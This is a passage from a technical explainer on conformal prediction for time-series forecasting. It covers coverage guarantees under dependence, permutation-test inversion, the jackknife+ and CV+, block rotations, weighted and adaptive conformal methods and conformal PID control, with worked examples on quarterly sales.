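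The first section's hit rate of 84% is 1.4 standard errors below 90%, given a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. If dependence doubled the standard error, the hit rate would be only 0.7 standard errors below 90%.

The analyst can estimate σ by dividing the calibration period into blocks and comparing their hit rates. If misses cluster, these hit rates vary more than they would for independent scores. With 512 calibration scores, tests using this estimate and the normal curve still gave false alarms 10.5% and 12.9% of the time in the two models. A correction based on Student's t distribution lowered the false-alarm rates to 4.8% and 6.2%.

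In a series with long memory, correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai and colleagues study forecast errors that are weighted sums of past normal shocks, where the weight on a shock j steps back is proportional to j^(−b) for large j. The hit rate is approximately normal if b is between 0.75 and 1. If b is below 0.75, the hit rate follows a non-normal distribution and its error shrinks like n^(1−2b), so halving the error at b = 0.6 takes 32 times as much data. Even with about a million calibration scores and a million test scores, the middle 95% of simulated hit rates for a nominal 90% interval ran from 84.3% to 94.0%.

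For such series, Zhai and colleagues repeat the procedure within the calibration period on pairs of short, neighboring blocks. They calibrate on the first block of each pair, count hits in the second, and use an estimate of the series' memory to rescale the resulting spread to the full sample. At b = 0.6 and the largest sample size, this test raised false alarms 5.7% of the time, compared with 44% for two standard methods that allow only for shorter dependence.

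A test of the block method used hourly electricity demand in New England over three successive windows of 8,760 hours, roughly the years 2023 to 2025. Each window had one purpose: the first to correct published day-ahead forecasts for calendar effects, the second to calibrate 90% intervals, and the third to count how often demand fell inside them. The hit rate was 91.2%. If the scores were exchangeable, 95% of hit rates would lie between 89.1% and 90.9%, so the intervals would seem too wide. The block method gives a range from 84.4% to 93.5%, so a hit rate of 91.2% looks ordinary.

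That conclusion assumes that long memory describes the errors reasonably well and that the two later years are alike. The range is also so wide that intervals with true coverage of 86% would usually pass the test, even with a full year of hourly outcomes.

### Why the bounds cannot usually be calculated

We know that β(5) is zero for the moving average because we know the process. A forecaster with real data would have to estimate β(τ) from a single record of the series, even though β(τ) depends on every possible event in two long stretches. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, observed that researchers never tested their mixing assumptions and had no method for estimating the coefficients. For common models, theory gave the general form of the decay but not the values. The paper's estimator, the first to work from a single series,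 approximates the process by one with a short memory.

*Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) provides estimators that approach the true coefficients for a much wider class of stationary series. But as *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (2024) explains, no rate of convergence can be given for so general a class, so the estimates have no margin of error for a record of 500 observations. Margins are available for Markov chains whose dependence on the past decays exponentially, but the user has to know that the series is such a chain. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, faces the same obstacle with slowly drifting series, where the best calibration window depends on constants that cannot be read directly from the data.

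The measure from Zhai and colleagues is easier to calculate when the equations of the process are known, but this doesn't help a forecaster who has only the data. Their block estimate of σ comes from the data, but it is justified only asymptotically. A forecaster who wants a numerical guarantee at a given sample size must therefore assume a limit on the dependence, and the guarantee may fail if that assumption is wrong.

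## How do permutation tests produce forecast intervals?

Split conformal prediction cannot use the observations that set the interval's width to fit the forecasting model as well. Other conformal methods avoid this waste by using a series of hypothesis tests. Each test assumes that next quarter's sales will equal a particular value and checks whether that value would be unusual among the past ones. The interval consists of the values that pass. The same approach works for a path of future values, such as sales over the next four quarters, and it can keep neighboring quarters together when reordering the data.

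### From a test to an interval

Permutation tests date back to R. A. Fisher's work in the 1930s. The analyst computes a score for every order of the observations. The p-value is the share of orders whose score is at least as large as that of the actual order. If the observations are exchangeable, every order was equally likely, so a p-value of α or less occurs with probability at most α.

Test inversion turns this into an interval:

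1. Propose a value for next quarter and add it to the end of the past data.
2. Compute a score for how badly the last value fits the data.
3. Compute the same score for every reordering, and find the p-value.
4. Keep the proposed value if the p-value exceeds α.

The interval misses the outcome only if the test rejects the true value. With that value added, the data are exchangeable, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. The test results for other values affect the interval's width but not its coverage.

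Suppose a manufacturer has only nine quarters of sales:

880, 920, 950, 970, 1,000, 1,010, 1,040, 1,090, 1,140.

The nine past values average 1,000. The score is the distance between the last value and the average of all ten values, including the proposed one. If the proposed value is 1,100, the average becomes 1,010 and the score is 90. The average is the same in all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten values, so the score depends only on which value comes last. Each value comes last in a tenth of the orders. Four values (880, 920, 1,100 and 1,140) are at least 90 from the average, so the p-value is 0.4 and a 90% interval includes 1,100. A proposed value of 1,200 is 180 from the new average, further than any other value, so its p-value is 0.1 and the interval excludes it.

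Repeating this for every possible value gives an interval from 825 to 1,150. If sales are exchangeable and ties are impossible, the interval's coverage is exactly 90%, because the true value has a one in ten chance of being the furthest from the average. Split conformal prediction would need all nine quarters for calibration, leaving none to estimate the average.

### Full conformal prediction

This calculation is an example of full conformal prediction, in which the forecaster refits the model with each proposed value included. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method is identical to a permutation test over all possible orders if the fitted model doesn't depend on the order of the data. The forecaster doesn't have to list the orders, because the p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new one. Least squares meets the condition, but exponential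 smoothing doesn't because it gives the most weight to recent values.

A model's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data. Here the model is fitted to the proposed value in the same way as to the past values, so their errors are comparable. The coverage guarantee therefore holds even if the model overfits, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. For example, a least-squares regression with more predictors than observations generally fits every proposed value perfectly, so all the errors are zero, no value is rejected, and the interval is infinite.

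A forecaster who tries 100 values for each of 20 forecasts has to fit the model 2,000 times. Shortcuts exist for linear regression and some related methods. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider full conformal prediction to require too much computation for other methods, even with moderately sized data sets.

### The jackknife and the jackknife+

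The jackknife is an older way to use all the data, with one fit per observation instead of one per proposed value. The forecaster leaves out each past observation in turn, fits the model to the others, and records the error Rᵢ in forecasting the one left out. A further fit to all the data gives the forecast ŷ, and the interval is

ŷ ± the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest Rᵢ.

Leave-one-out errors come from models fitted to n − 1 observations, while the forecast comes from a model fitted to n. Barber and colleagues show that this small difference rules out any general coverage guarantee, even though each error is measured on data that the model has not seen. In their example, the outcome is always zero. A contrived fitting method forecasts zero for cases in its fitting data and, for any new case, forecasts the number of observations in that data. With 20 observations, each leave-one-out model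 forecasts 19 for the omitted case and has an error of 19. The full model forecasts 20 for a new case, so the interval runs from 1 to 39 and never contains the outcome.

The jackknife+ from Barber and colleagues uses the leave-one-out models for the new forecast as well. Let ŷ₋ᵢ be the forecast for next quarter from the model fitted without observation i. The interval runs

from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of ŷ₋ᵢ − Rᵢ
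to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of ŷ₋ᵢ + Rᵢ.

In the perverse example, every ŷ₋ᵢ is 19, so the interval runs from 0 to 38 and just includes the outcome. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) points out that the change restores a symmetry between past and future. The same model, fitted without observation i or the new one, now forecasts both.

For the nine quarters of sales, leaving out 1,140 gives an average of 982.5 and an error of 157.5, so the range for that quarter is 825 to 1,140. Leaving out 880 gives a range of 880 to 1,150. With nine observations and a 90% target, the jackknife+ takes the lowest lower end and the highest upper end, so the forecast interval is 825 to 1,150.

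| Method | 90% interval | Model fits | Coverage guaranteed for any symmetric model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error of the fitted model | 860 to 1,140 | 1 | None |
| Jackknife | 842.5 to 1,157.5 | 10 | None |
| Jackknife+ | 825 to 1,150 | 9 | 80% |
| Jackknife-minmax | 825 to 1,172.5 | 9 | 90% |
| Full conformal | 825 to 1,150 | One per proposed value | 90% |

When the forecast is a simple average, the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction give the same interval, so the jackknife+ also has exactly 90% coverage here. For other models, it guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage.

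### Why the jackknife+ guarantee is 80% and not 90%

The proof treats the comparison of errors as a tournament. Suppose there are 99 past observations and one new one, and the target coverage is 90%.

1. For each pair of the 100 observations, fit the model to the other 98 and forecast both. The observation with the larger error wins.
2. The jackknife+ interval misses the new observation only if that observation wins against at least 90 of the 99 past ones.
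3. An observation with at least 90 wins has at most nine losses. If s observations have that many wins, they also play s(s − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and these matches produce at most 9s losses. So (s − 1)/2 is at most 9, and s is at most 19.
4. By exchangeability, each of the 100 observations is equally likely to be the new one. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 19%.

If every match used the same model, the errors would have a single ranking, and only the ten observations with the largest errors could win 90 or more matches. But each pair has its own model, so the results can be circular. Observation A can have a larger error than B, B than C, and C than A. Almost twice as many observations can therefore win 90 or more matches.

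Barber and colleagues construct data and a fitting method for which coverage falls to about 1 − 2α, so the factor of two is unavoidable without further assumptions. By their formula, a 90% interval from a million observations covers at most about 82% of outcomes in that case. Their jackknife-minmax method restores the full 1 − α guarantee by taking the range from the lowest to the highest leave-one-out forecast and extending both ends by the same error that the jackknife uses, but its intervals are usually too wide.

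### Fewer fits with CV+

Fitting a model n times can still take too long. CV+ divides the data into K groups and leaves out a whole group at a time, so it needs only K fits. Each observation's error and its forecast for next quarter come from the model fitted without its group, and the limits follow from the same ranking as in the jackknife+. Coverage is at least

1 − 2α − min { 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1), (1 − K/n)/(K + 1) }.

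With 100 observations in ten groups and a 90% target, this guarantees only 71.8% coverage. The models are also fitted to fewer observations, which tends to make the intervals slightly wider. Paul and Schaffer recommend the jackknife+ and CV+ to economists because they balance computing time and efficient use of data better than either full or split conformal prediction.

Some models do not need refitting. In least-squares regression, reweighting the ordinary residuals gives the leave-one-out errors. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, the forecaster can predict observation i using only the trees that were grown without it. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends the jackknife+ to grouped data by leaving out one group per fit.

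### When the jackknife is good enough

The jackknife fails when removing one observation changes the forecast substantially. Barber and colleagues prove that if the change is at most ε with probability at least 1 − ν, a jackknife interval widened by ε on each side has coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. A jackknife+ interval widened by 2ε on each side has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν.

For example, a nearest-neighbor forecaster might average the outcomes of the five most similar past cases. Removing one of n cases affects a forecast only if that case is among the five, so ε is zero and ν is 5/n. With 50,000 cases and a 90% target, coverage is at least 88% for the jackknife and 86% for the jackknife+. With 500 cases, these bounds fall to 70% and 50%, so the general 80% guarantee for the jackknife+ is stronger. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic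 stability* (2023) shows that the two methods become equivalent in large samples when the forecaster is stable.

Barber and colleagues also simulated 90% intervals for least-squares regressions with 100 observations and between 5 and 200 predictors. Least squares is unstable when the number of predictors is close to the number of observations. At 100 predictors, the jackknife intervals covered only about 50% of outcomes, while the jackknife+ intervals covered about 90% and were only slightly wider. With far fewer or far more predictors, the two methods gave nearly identical results. Split conformal prediction also covered about 90% throughout, but its intervals were widest near 50 predictors because it fitted the model to only 50 observations.

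Barber and colleagues found similar results on three real data sets, which covered crime rates in US communities, comments on blog posts and use of medical services. They fitted three types of model to random samples of 200 cases and forecast the rest. The jackknife and jackknife+ both had coverage very close to 90%. Jackknife intervals were typically the narrowest, followed by those from the jackknife+, CV+ with ten groups, and split conformal prediction. These results support using the jackknife+ on exchangeable cases, but tests on random samples give little evidence about how well it forecasts later values of a time series.

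### Moving blocks instead of single observations

Shuffling a time series one observation at a time destroys the dependence between neighbors. *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) therefore uses only reorderings that keep most neighbors together. Its method also tests several future values at once.

Suppose the manufacturer has 96 past quarters and wants a 90% region for the next four:

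1. Propose a path of four future values and add it to the data, which makes 100 quarters.
2. Fit the model to all 100 quarters and compute the residuals.
3. Divide the quarters into 25 blocks of four, and add up the absolute residuals in each block.
4. Find the share of blocks whose sum is at least as large as that of the last block, counting the last block itself. This is the p-value.
5. Keep the path if the p-value exceeds 0.1.

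Each block corresponds to one reordering of the series. Moving the first year to the end puts year 1 in last place, moving the next year to the end puts year 2 there, and so on until the original order returns. If Π is the set of these 25 rotations, Z the extended series, Z^π a rotated version and S the score for the last block, then

p = (number of π in Π with S(Z^π) ≥ S(Z)) / 25.

If the fitting method ignores the order of the data, rotating the series only rotates the residuals, so one fit per proposed path is enough. Otherwise, each path may need 25 fits.

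With 25 blocks, the p-value moves in steps of 0.04, so the region includes a path only if p is at least 0.12. This requires at least two past years with residuals as large in total as the proposed year's. Suppose the three largest sums for past years are 520, 460 and 410 units. A path with a sum of 440 has p = 3/25 = 0.12 and is included, but a path with a sum of 480 has p = 2/25 = 0.08 and is excluded. In practice, the sums for past years also change slightly from path to path because of the refitting.

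If each of the 25 years is equally likely to be in last place and there are no ties, the true path has one of the two largest sums with probability 2/25, so coverage is 92%, a little above the target. The 92% applies to the path as a whole. The shape of the forecast region depends on the score. With the sum of absolute residuals, a path can have a residual of 440 in a single quarter or 110 in each of the four. Using the largest residual in each block instead would set the same limit for every quarter.

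Searching for the region can take a lot of computation. With 100 possible values for each quarter, there are 100 million paths over four quarters. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that forecasts for several periods usually require using the structure of the specific problem.

The minimum calibration sizes for split conformal prediction apply here to past years instead of single errors, so a 99% region needs at least 99 years of data. With fewer years, every path passes the test.

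Sliding blocks give p-values in finer steps. The manufacturer moves one quarter at a time to the end of the series, which gives 100 rotations and steps of 0.01. A 90% region then includes every path with a p-value of at least 0.11. But neighboring blocks share three of their four quarters, so 100 overlapping sums contain much less information than 100 non-overlapping ones. Three of the blocks also join quarters from the end of the series to quarters from its beginning.

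### Why the reorderings must form a group

A set of reorderings forms a group if applying any two in succession gives a member of the set, and if for each member the set also contains the reordering that undoes it. Moving the first three years to the end and then the next five is the same as moving the first eight, so the 25 rotations form a group. Applying all 25 rotations to any rotated version of the series therefore produces the same 25 series. The threshold that a score has to exceed is then the same whichever of the 25 is the real series, so the rank argument applies.

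A permutation test can fail if its permutations do not form a group. For example, a test on three exchangeable values might use the position of the largest (1, 2 or 3) as its score and compare the actual order with just one other, in which the first value moves to the end. If the largest value is in position 2 or 3, the move lowers the score, so the p-value is 1/2. This happens with probability 2/3, but a valid p-value would be 1/2 or less at most half the time. A 50% region based on this test would therefore cover the truth only a third of the time. Adding the remaining rotation completes the group. The three scores are then always 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so the p-value is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with equal probability.

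Another way to repair the test is to randomize it. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) shows that any fixed set of reorderings gives a valid p-value if the analyst first draws one member of the set at random and applies its reversal before each of the others. In the example, the analyst compares the actual order half the time with the order after a move to the end, and half the time with the order after the opposite move. The p-value is 1/2 with probability 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other, which averages to the correct 1/2. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) uses this result to justify a test based on a small set of swaps, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a similar guarantee from a more general inequality. The reorderings therefore don't have to form a group for the test to be valid, but a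 group makes the random draw unnecessary, so two analysts with the same data get the same region.

### When is the block method exact?

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove two theorems about coverage. The exact one has two conditions:

- The series has the same joint distribution after any of the reorderings in the set.
- The reorderings form a group.

The region then contains the true path with probability at least 1 − α, at any sample size and however poor the model is. Exchangeable data satisfy the first condition. So do data in which whole years are exchangeable, even if the quarters within a year depend strongly on one another. Sales with a fixed seasonal pattern and independent random variation are an example. Separate blocks of four quarters give an exact guarantee here, because moving whole years keeps each season in its place. Sliding blocks generally don't, because moving a single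 quarter shifts the seasons.

Ordinary time series don't satisfy the condition, even when they are stationary. In a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9, neighboring values have a correlation of 0.9. Any rotation of the 100 quarters places the last value directly before the first, although the two were 99 quarters apart and have a correlation of only about 0.00003. The rotated series therefore has a different joint distribution from the original. The method is exact for exchangeable data or exchangeable blocks, but only the approximate theorem applies to most series that people want to forecast.

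### What the approximate theorem requires

The approximate theorem compares the scores with those of an ideal forecaster who knows the true model, so that the residuals are the true random errors. Its conditions are:

- **Ergodicity.** With probability at least 1 − γ₁, the distribution of the ideal scores over all the reorderings is within δ₁ of their true distribution.
- **Accuracy.** With probability at least 1 − γ₂, the actual scores are close to the ideal ones. The root mean squared difference over all reorderings is at most δ₂, and so is the difference for the original order. The density of the ideal score must also never exceed some constant D.

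Coverage then differs from 1 − α by at most

6δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

All these terms except D shrink towards zero as the series grows, if the model is right and its estimates converge. But the bound is loose. Even if δ₁, δ₂, γ₁ and γ₂ are all 0.001 and D is 1, it allows an error of 14 percentage points, mostly because of the square root.

To establish ergodicity, Chernozhukov and colleagues assume strong mixing, which despite its name is a weaker condition than the β-mixing of the previous section. It limits how far the joint probability of a past event and a distant future event can differ from the product of their separate probabilities. If these limits add up to at most M over all time gaps, then for K separate blocks the probability that the ergodicity error exceeds δ₁ is at most

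(1 + 4M)/(Kδ₁²) × (3 + ½ log₂ K)².

For 25 blocks this exceeds 1 even if the blocks are independent, so it gives no information about the manufacturer's region. Reducing δ₁ to 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 1.4 million independent blocks. The theorem is a reason the method should work in long series, but it gives no useful guarantee for 25 years of quarterly data.

The accuracy condition is also a restriction, because the model has to approach the best forecaster, whereas the dependence bounds for split conformal prediction hold even for a poor one. *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2017), a companion paper on policy evaluation, shows that a wrong model can also give approximately correct results if the data are stationary and weakly dependent and small changes in the data have little effect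 on the fit.

### Simulations with dependent errors

In their 2018 paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 90% intervals for one future value. The outcome depended on five of 100 predictors, and its errors followed a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ between 0 and 0.95. They fitted the model by lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ran 2,000 simulations each for series of 100 and 200 observations. Coverage was very close to 90% for a wide range of ρ and fell short only when ρ was very high.

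This result is encouraging, but the simulation did not test four-quarter regions. With one future value, the blocks have length one, and lasso ignores the order of the data, so the p-value is the rank of the last residual among all the residuals, as in full conformal prediction. The simulation therefore shows that full conformal prediction can tolerate considerable dependence in the errors. The forecaster also had the right form of model and knew the future values of the predictors, which were independent over time.

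The intervals' average width was roughly constant up to ρ = 0.6 and then fell faster and faster. A likely reason is that highly persistent errors move slowly, so a short record contains only part of their usual range. Even so, these intervals are wider than necessary when ρ is high, because they don't use the last error to predict the next one. At ρ = 0.9, that prediction would leave a remainder with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times that of the whole error, so an accurate model of the errors could make the interval less than half as wide. The policy paper suggests adding an autoregression of the errors to the forecast for this reason.

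That paper also shows how much it matters to include the proposed values when fitting. It estimates what would have happened without a policy, using untreated regions for comparison. Proposing a size for the policy's effect determines the missing no-policy outcome, just as proposing a future value supplies the missing observation in forecasting. The simulations tested the true effect at the 10% level, with 50 comparison regions and autoregressive errors. With 19 earlier periods, the rejection rate was close to 10% when the fit included the proposed outcome, but not when it used only the earlier periods. Including the proposed outcome with 19 periods gave more accurate rejection rates than leaving it out with 99.

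For real data, Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend a placebo test. The manufacturer could treat the last four known quarters as unknown and check whether the region includes the actual path. If the p-value is very small, the model or the assumption of stationary errors is probably wrong. A larger p-value is weak reassurance, since it comes from a single year.

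## What can be guaranteed when conditions change?

The bounds on the loss of coverage from dependence assume a stationary series. Calm and turbulent quarters may cluster, but their long-run mix stays the same, so a long enough calibration set contains both in the right proportion. When the process changes, a longer record doesn't help. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose daily traffic permanently triples on December 1, after it appears in a viral video. Errors from January to November contain almost no information about errors in December.

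Suppose the manufacturer's forecast errors are normal and their standard deviation suddenly doubles. A 90% interval based on earlier errors then covers 59% of outcomes, whether the calibration set has 500 errors or 50,000. Adding new errors to the set corrects this only slowly. With 500 errors from before the change and 100 from after it, coverage is still about 67%.

Forecasters can respond by giving recent errors more weight, by widening the interval after each miss, or by continually re-estimating the error distribution. These methods have different guarantees, and none ensures 90% coverage immediately after an unforeseen change.

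### Weighting recent errors

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, replace the ranking of past scores with a weighted ranking. The forecaster gives each past score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the next score a weight of 1. Each past score's share of the total is

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The half-width is the smallest past score q for which the scores no larger than q have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If no past score is large enough, the interval is infinite. Equal weights of 1 give ordinary split conformal prediction. A common alternative is geometric decay, with weight ρ for the latest score, ρ² for the one before it, and so on.

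Suppose the manufacturer's 19 calibration errors are in time order and ρ is 0.99. The largest error, 236 units, has a weight of 0.91. The other 18 have a combined share of 89.5%, just short of the required 90%, so the half-width rises from 171 units to 236. With ρ = 0.9, all 19 errors have a combined share of only 88.6%, and the interval is infinite. For a finite interval, the past weights must add up to at least 1/α − 1, which is also the minimum number of errors in the unweighted method. With geometric decay, ρ must therefore exceed 1 − α, however long the record is.

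To bound the loss of coverage, let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new observation and observation i trade places. Let d(R, Rⁱ) be the largest difference between the two lists in the probability of any event. Barber and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ pᵢ d(R, Rⁱ).

The argument has three steps for a forecaster fitted to separate data:

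1. Call a score extreme if it exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of its own list. Extreme scores have at most a share α of the weight, so a position picked at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, is extreme with probability at most α.
2. If the interval misses, the new score is extreme, and it is still extreme after trading places with score i, because no past score has more weight than the new one.
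3. The probability that position i is extreme differs between R and Rⁱ by at most d(R, Rⁱ). Averaging over positions gives a miss probability of at most α plus the weighted sum of these distances.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero. Weighting then does not reduce the guaranteed coverage, but it usually makes the interval's width more variable because the interval depends on fewer errors. In a strongly dependent series, swapping observations can produce large distances even if the distribution stays the same, so the bound is most useful for independent observations whose distribution changes.

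If the distribution of independent data changed abruptly k steps ago, observations since then have the same distribution as the next one, so their distances are zero. Older observations may have a completely different distribution, but their combined share of the weight is at most ρᵏ, which limits the loss of coverage. With ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most 37 percentage points when k is 100 and 5 points when k is 300. A nominal 90% interval therefore has guaranteed coverage of 53% after 100 steps and 85% after 300. With equal weights and 1,000 observations, 100 of them since the change, the possible loss is 90 points, which leaves no guarantee.

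These are worst cases. In the example where the standard deviation doubles, weights with ρ = 0.99 give coverage of about 86% after 100 new errors, compared with 67% for equal weights. Faster decay gives a better bound, but with ρ = 0.95 the interval depends on so few errors that its width is unstable. The past weights also never add up to more than 19, so a 95% interval is always infinite.

If conditions drift gradually, so that the probability of any event changes by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this is 2 percentage points for a record of any length. With equal weights the bound is εn, which is 10 points for 1,000 observations and grows as the record gets longer. Forecasters rarely know ε. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of how conditions change is enough to choose sensible weights, but it doesn't provide a numerical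 guarantee. They leave the best choice of weights as an open question.

Forecasters can also give old data less weight when they fit the model. In a simulation by Barber and colleagues, the coefficients of a regression changed abruptly twice. Full conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 83.5% of outcomes. Weighting the errors raised coverage to 88.4%, and also weighting the observations in the fit raised it to 90.6%. The intervals from this last version were also narrower than the unweighted ones, because its forecasts adapted to the new coefficients.

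### When the inputs shift in a known way

In 2019, Tibshirani and co-authors proposed a different weighting for cases where the inputs to a forecast change but the relationship between inputs and outcome does not. It weights each calibration case by the probability of its inputs under the new conditions divided by their probability under the old ones.

In the first section's example, one quarter in five was turbulent, and an interval of ± 204 units covered 97.5% of outcomes in calm quarters and 60% in turbulent ones. If half of all quarters become turbulent, overall coverage falls to 79%. The correct weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for turbulent quarters and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for calm ones. With a large calibration set, these weights widen the interval to about ± 312 and restore 90% coverage.

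As *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes, this guarantee depends on correct weights. A forecaster who estimates them from many inputs may get them badly wrong, and the guarantee then fails even if the inputs never shifted. Weights that depend only on the age of the data keep their guarantee when nothing has shifted, but they can't use advance knowledge of a shift, such as a forecast that next year will be turbulent.

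### Adaptive conformal inference

Both kinds of weighting need past cases that resemble the next one. To guarantee coverage at every date with no assumptions at all, a forecaster would have to issue infinite intervals, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, aim for correct long-run coverage instead. Their method, usually called ACI, issues an interval with nominal coverage 1 − αₜ and adjusts αₜ after each outcome:

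αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With a 90% target and γ = 0.05, each hit raises αₜ by 0.005 and makes the next interval slightly narrower. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, as much as nine hits raise it, and makes the next interval wider.

The table shows invented outcomes for seven quarters. For simplicity, the half-widths come from a fixed set of past errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 91 units.

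| Quarter | αₜ | Half-width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 150 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 148 | Hit |
| 3 | 0.110 | 145 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.065 | 168 | Miss |
| 5 | 0.020 | 212 | Miss |
| 6 | −0.025 | Infinite | Hit |
| 7 | −0.020 | Infinite | Hit |

After three misses in a row, αₜ is negative, which would mean a nominal coverage above 100%. The forecaster then issues infinite intervals, which can't miss, for at least five quarters while αₜ climbs back to zero. If αₜ ever exceeds 1, the forecaster issues an empty interval, which always misses.

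These two rules are enough to prove a bound on the long-run error:

1. Each update changes αₜ by less than γ. When αₜ is below 0 it can only rise, and when it is above 1 it can only fall, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up T updates gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γT(α − m) at t = T, where m is the share of misses.
3. The excess share of misses, m − α, is therefore the total fall in αₜ since the start, divided by γT. By the first step, this fall is at most α₁ + γ, and the total rise is at most 1 − α₁ + γ.

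It follows that

|m − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19/T, or 3.8 percentage points after 500 forecasts. The bound on excess misses is tighter, at (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 0.6 points. Coverage over the 500 forecasts must therefore be between 89.4% and 93.8%.

The proof only adds up the updates, so it requires no probability model and holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each interval first. The intervals don't have to come from conformal prediction either. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that completely random intervals would satisfy the same bound, as long as the forecaster follows the rules for when αₜ is below 0 or above 1.

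### What long-run coverage leaves open

That generality is also the main objection to the guarantee. Suppose the opponent places every outcome just outside the interval whenever the interval is finite. αₜ soon falls below zero, and from then on about nine intervals in ten are infinite, while the rest are finite and miss. Long-run coverage is 90%, but none of the intervals is useful. Liang, Ren and Chen stress in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) that correct long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any one time nor informative intervals.

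Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, studied a version that adjusts the half-width directly with a fixed step. They proved that even when the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, there are infinitely many times when the interval is certain to miss and infinitely many when it is certain to hit.

The usual swings grow with the step size, γ. If the errors are independent draws from a known continuous distribution, αₜ has mean α and variance γα(1 − α)/2, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across forecasts is then 4.7 percentage points with γ = 0.05 and 1.5 points with γ = 0.005.

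Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ to 0.005 in their experiments because it kept αₜ fairly stable while still letting it adapt. With that value, the long-run bound still allows average coverage over 500 forecasts to miss its target by 36 percentage points. Their theory suggests making γ proportional to the square root of the typical change in the ideal αₜ from one date to the next, but a forecaster doesn't know the size of that change.

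The step size γ also determines what the method guarantees over shorter periods. Adding up the updates over any m consecutive forecasts shows that coverage differs from the target by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γm). With γ = 0.05, this limit is 22 percentage points for 100 forecasts. With γ = 0.005, it exceeds 100 points, so the method guarantees nothing about coverage over 100 forecasts.

### Tuning the step and covering shorter periods

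Gibbs and Candès addressed the choice of γ in a second paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). They run several copies of the method with different step sizes and combine the results based on each copy's past performance. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), this approach gives a coverage guarantee over all periods of a chosen length if the distribution of scores is smooth enough, but it biases long-run coverage.

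In 2023 Bhatnagar and co-authors extended the approach to periods of every length at once. The 2026 paper describes their result as a coverage guarantee. In another 2026 paper, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma instead classify it as a bound on quantile loss, the penalty that quantile regression minimizes. They note that such a bound doesn't by itself imply correct coverage.

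Another way to avoid instability is to make the steps smaller over time. For the version that adjusts the half-width directly, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that the long-run error is at most

(B + η₁)/(ηₜT) at t = T,

where all scores are between 0 and B, the initial half-width is in the same range, and the step ηₜ never increases. If the data are independent draws from one continuous distribution with a unique 90% point, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, coverage at each date also converges to 90%. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) qualify.

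A shrinking step gives a much weaker guarantee when conditions change. Suppose no sales forecast is off by more than 600 units. With a constant step of 100 units, the long-run error after 500 forecasts is at most 1.4 percentage points. If the step starts at 100 units and shrinks like t^(−0.6), the bound after 500 forecasts is 58 points, and after a million it is still 2.8 points. The forecaster can also reset the step to a larger value after an apparent change. The long-run error still tends to zero if resets become rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

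### Conformal PID control

In conformal PID control, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani add terms from control engineering to the feedback rule. A standard PID controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's trend. Their method has three corresponding parts.

Quantile tracking adjusts the half-width q directly:

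qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(missₜ − α).

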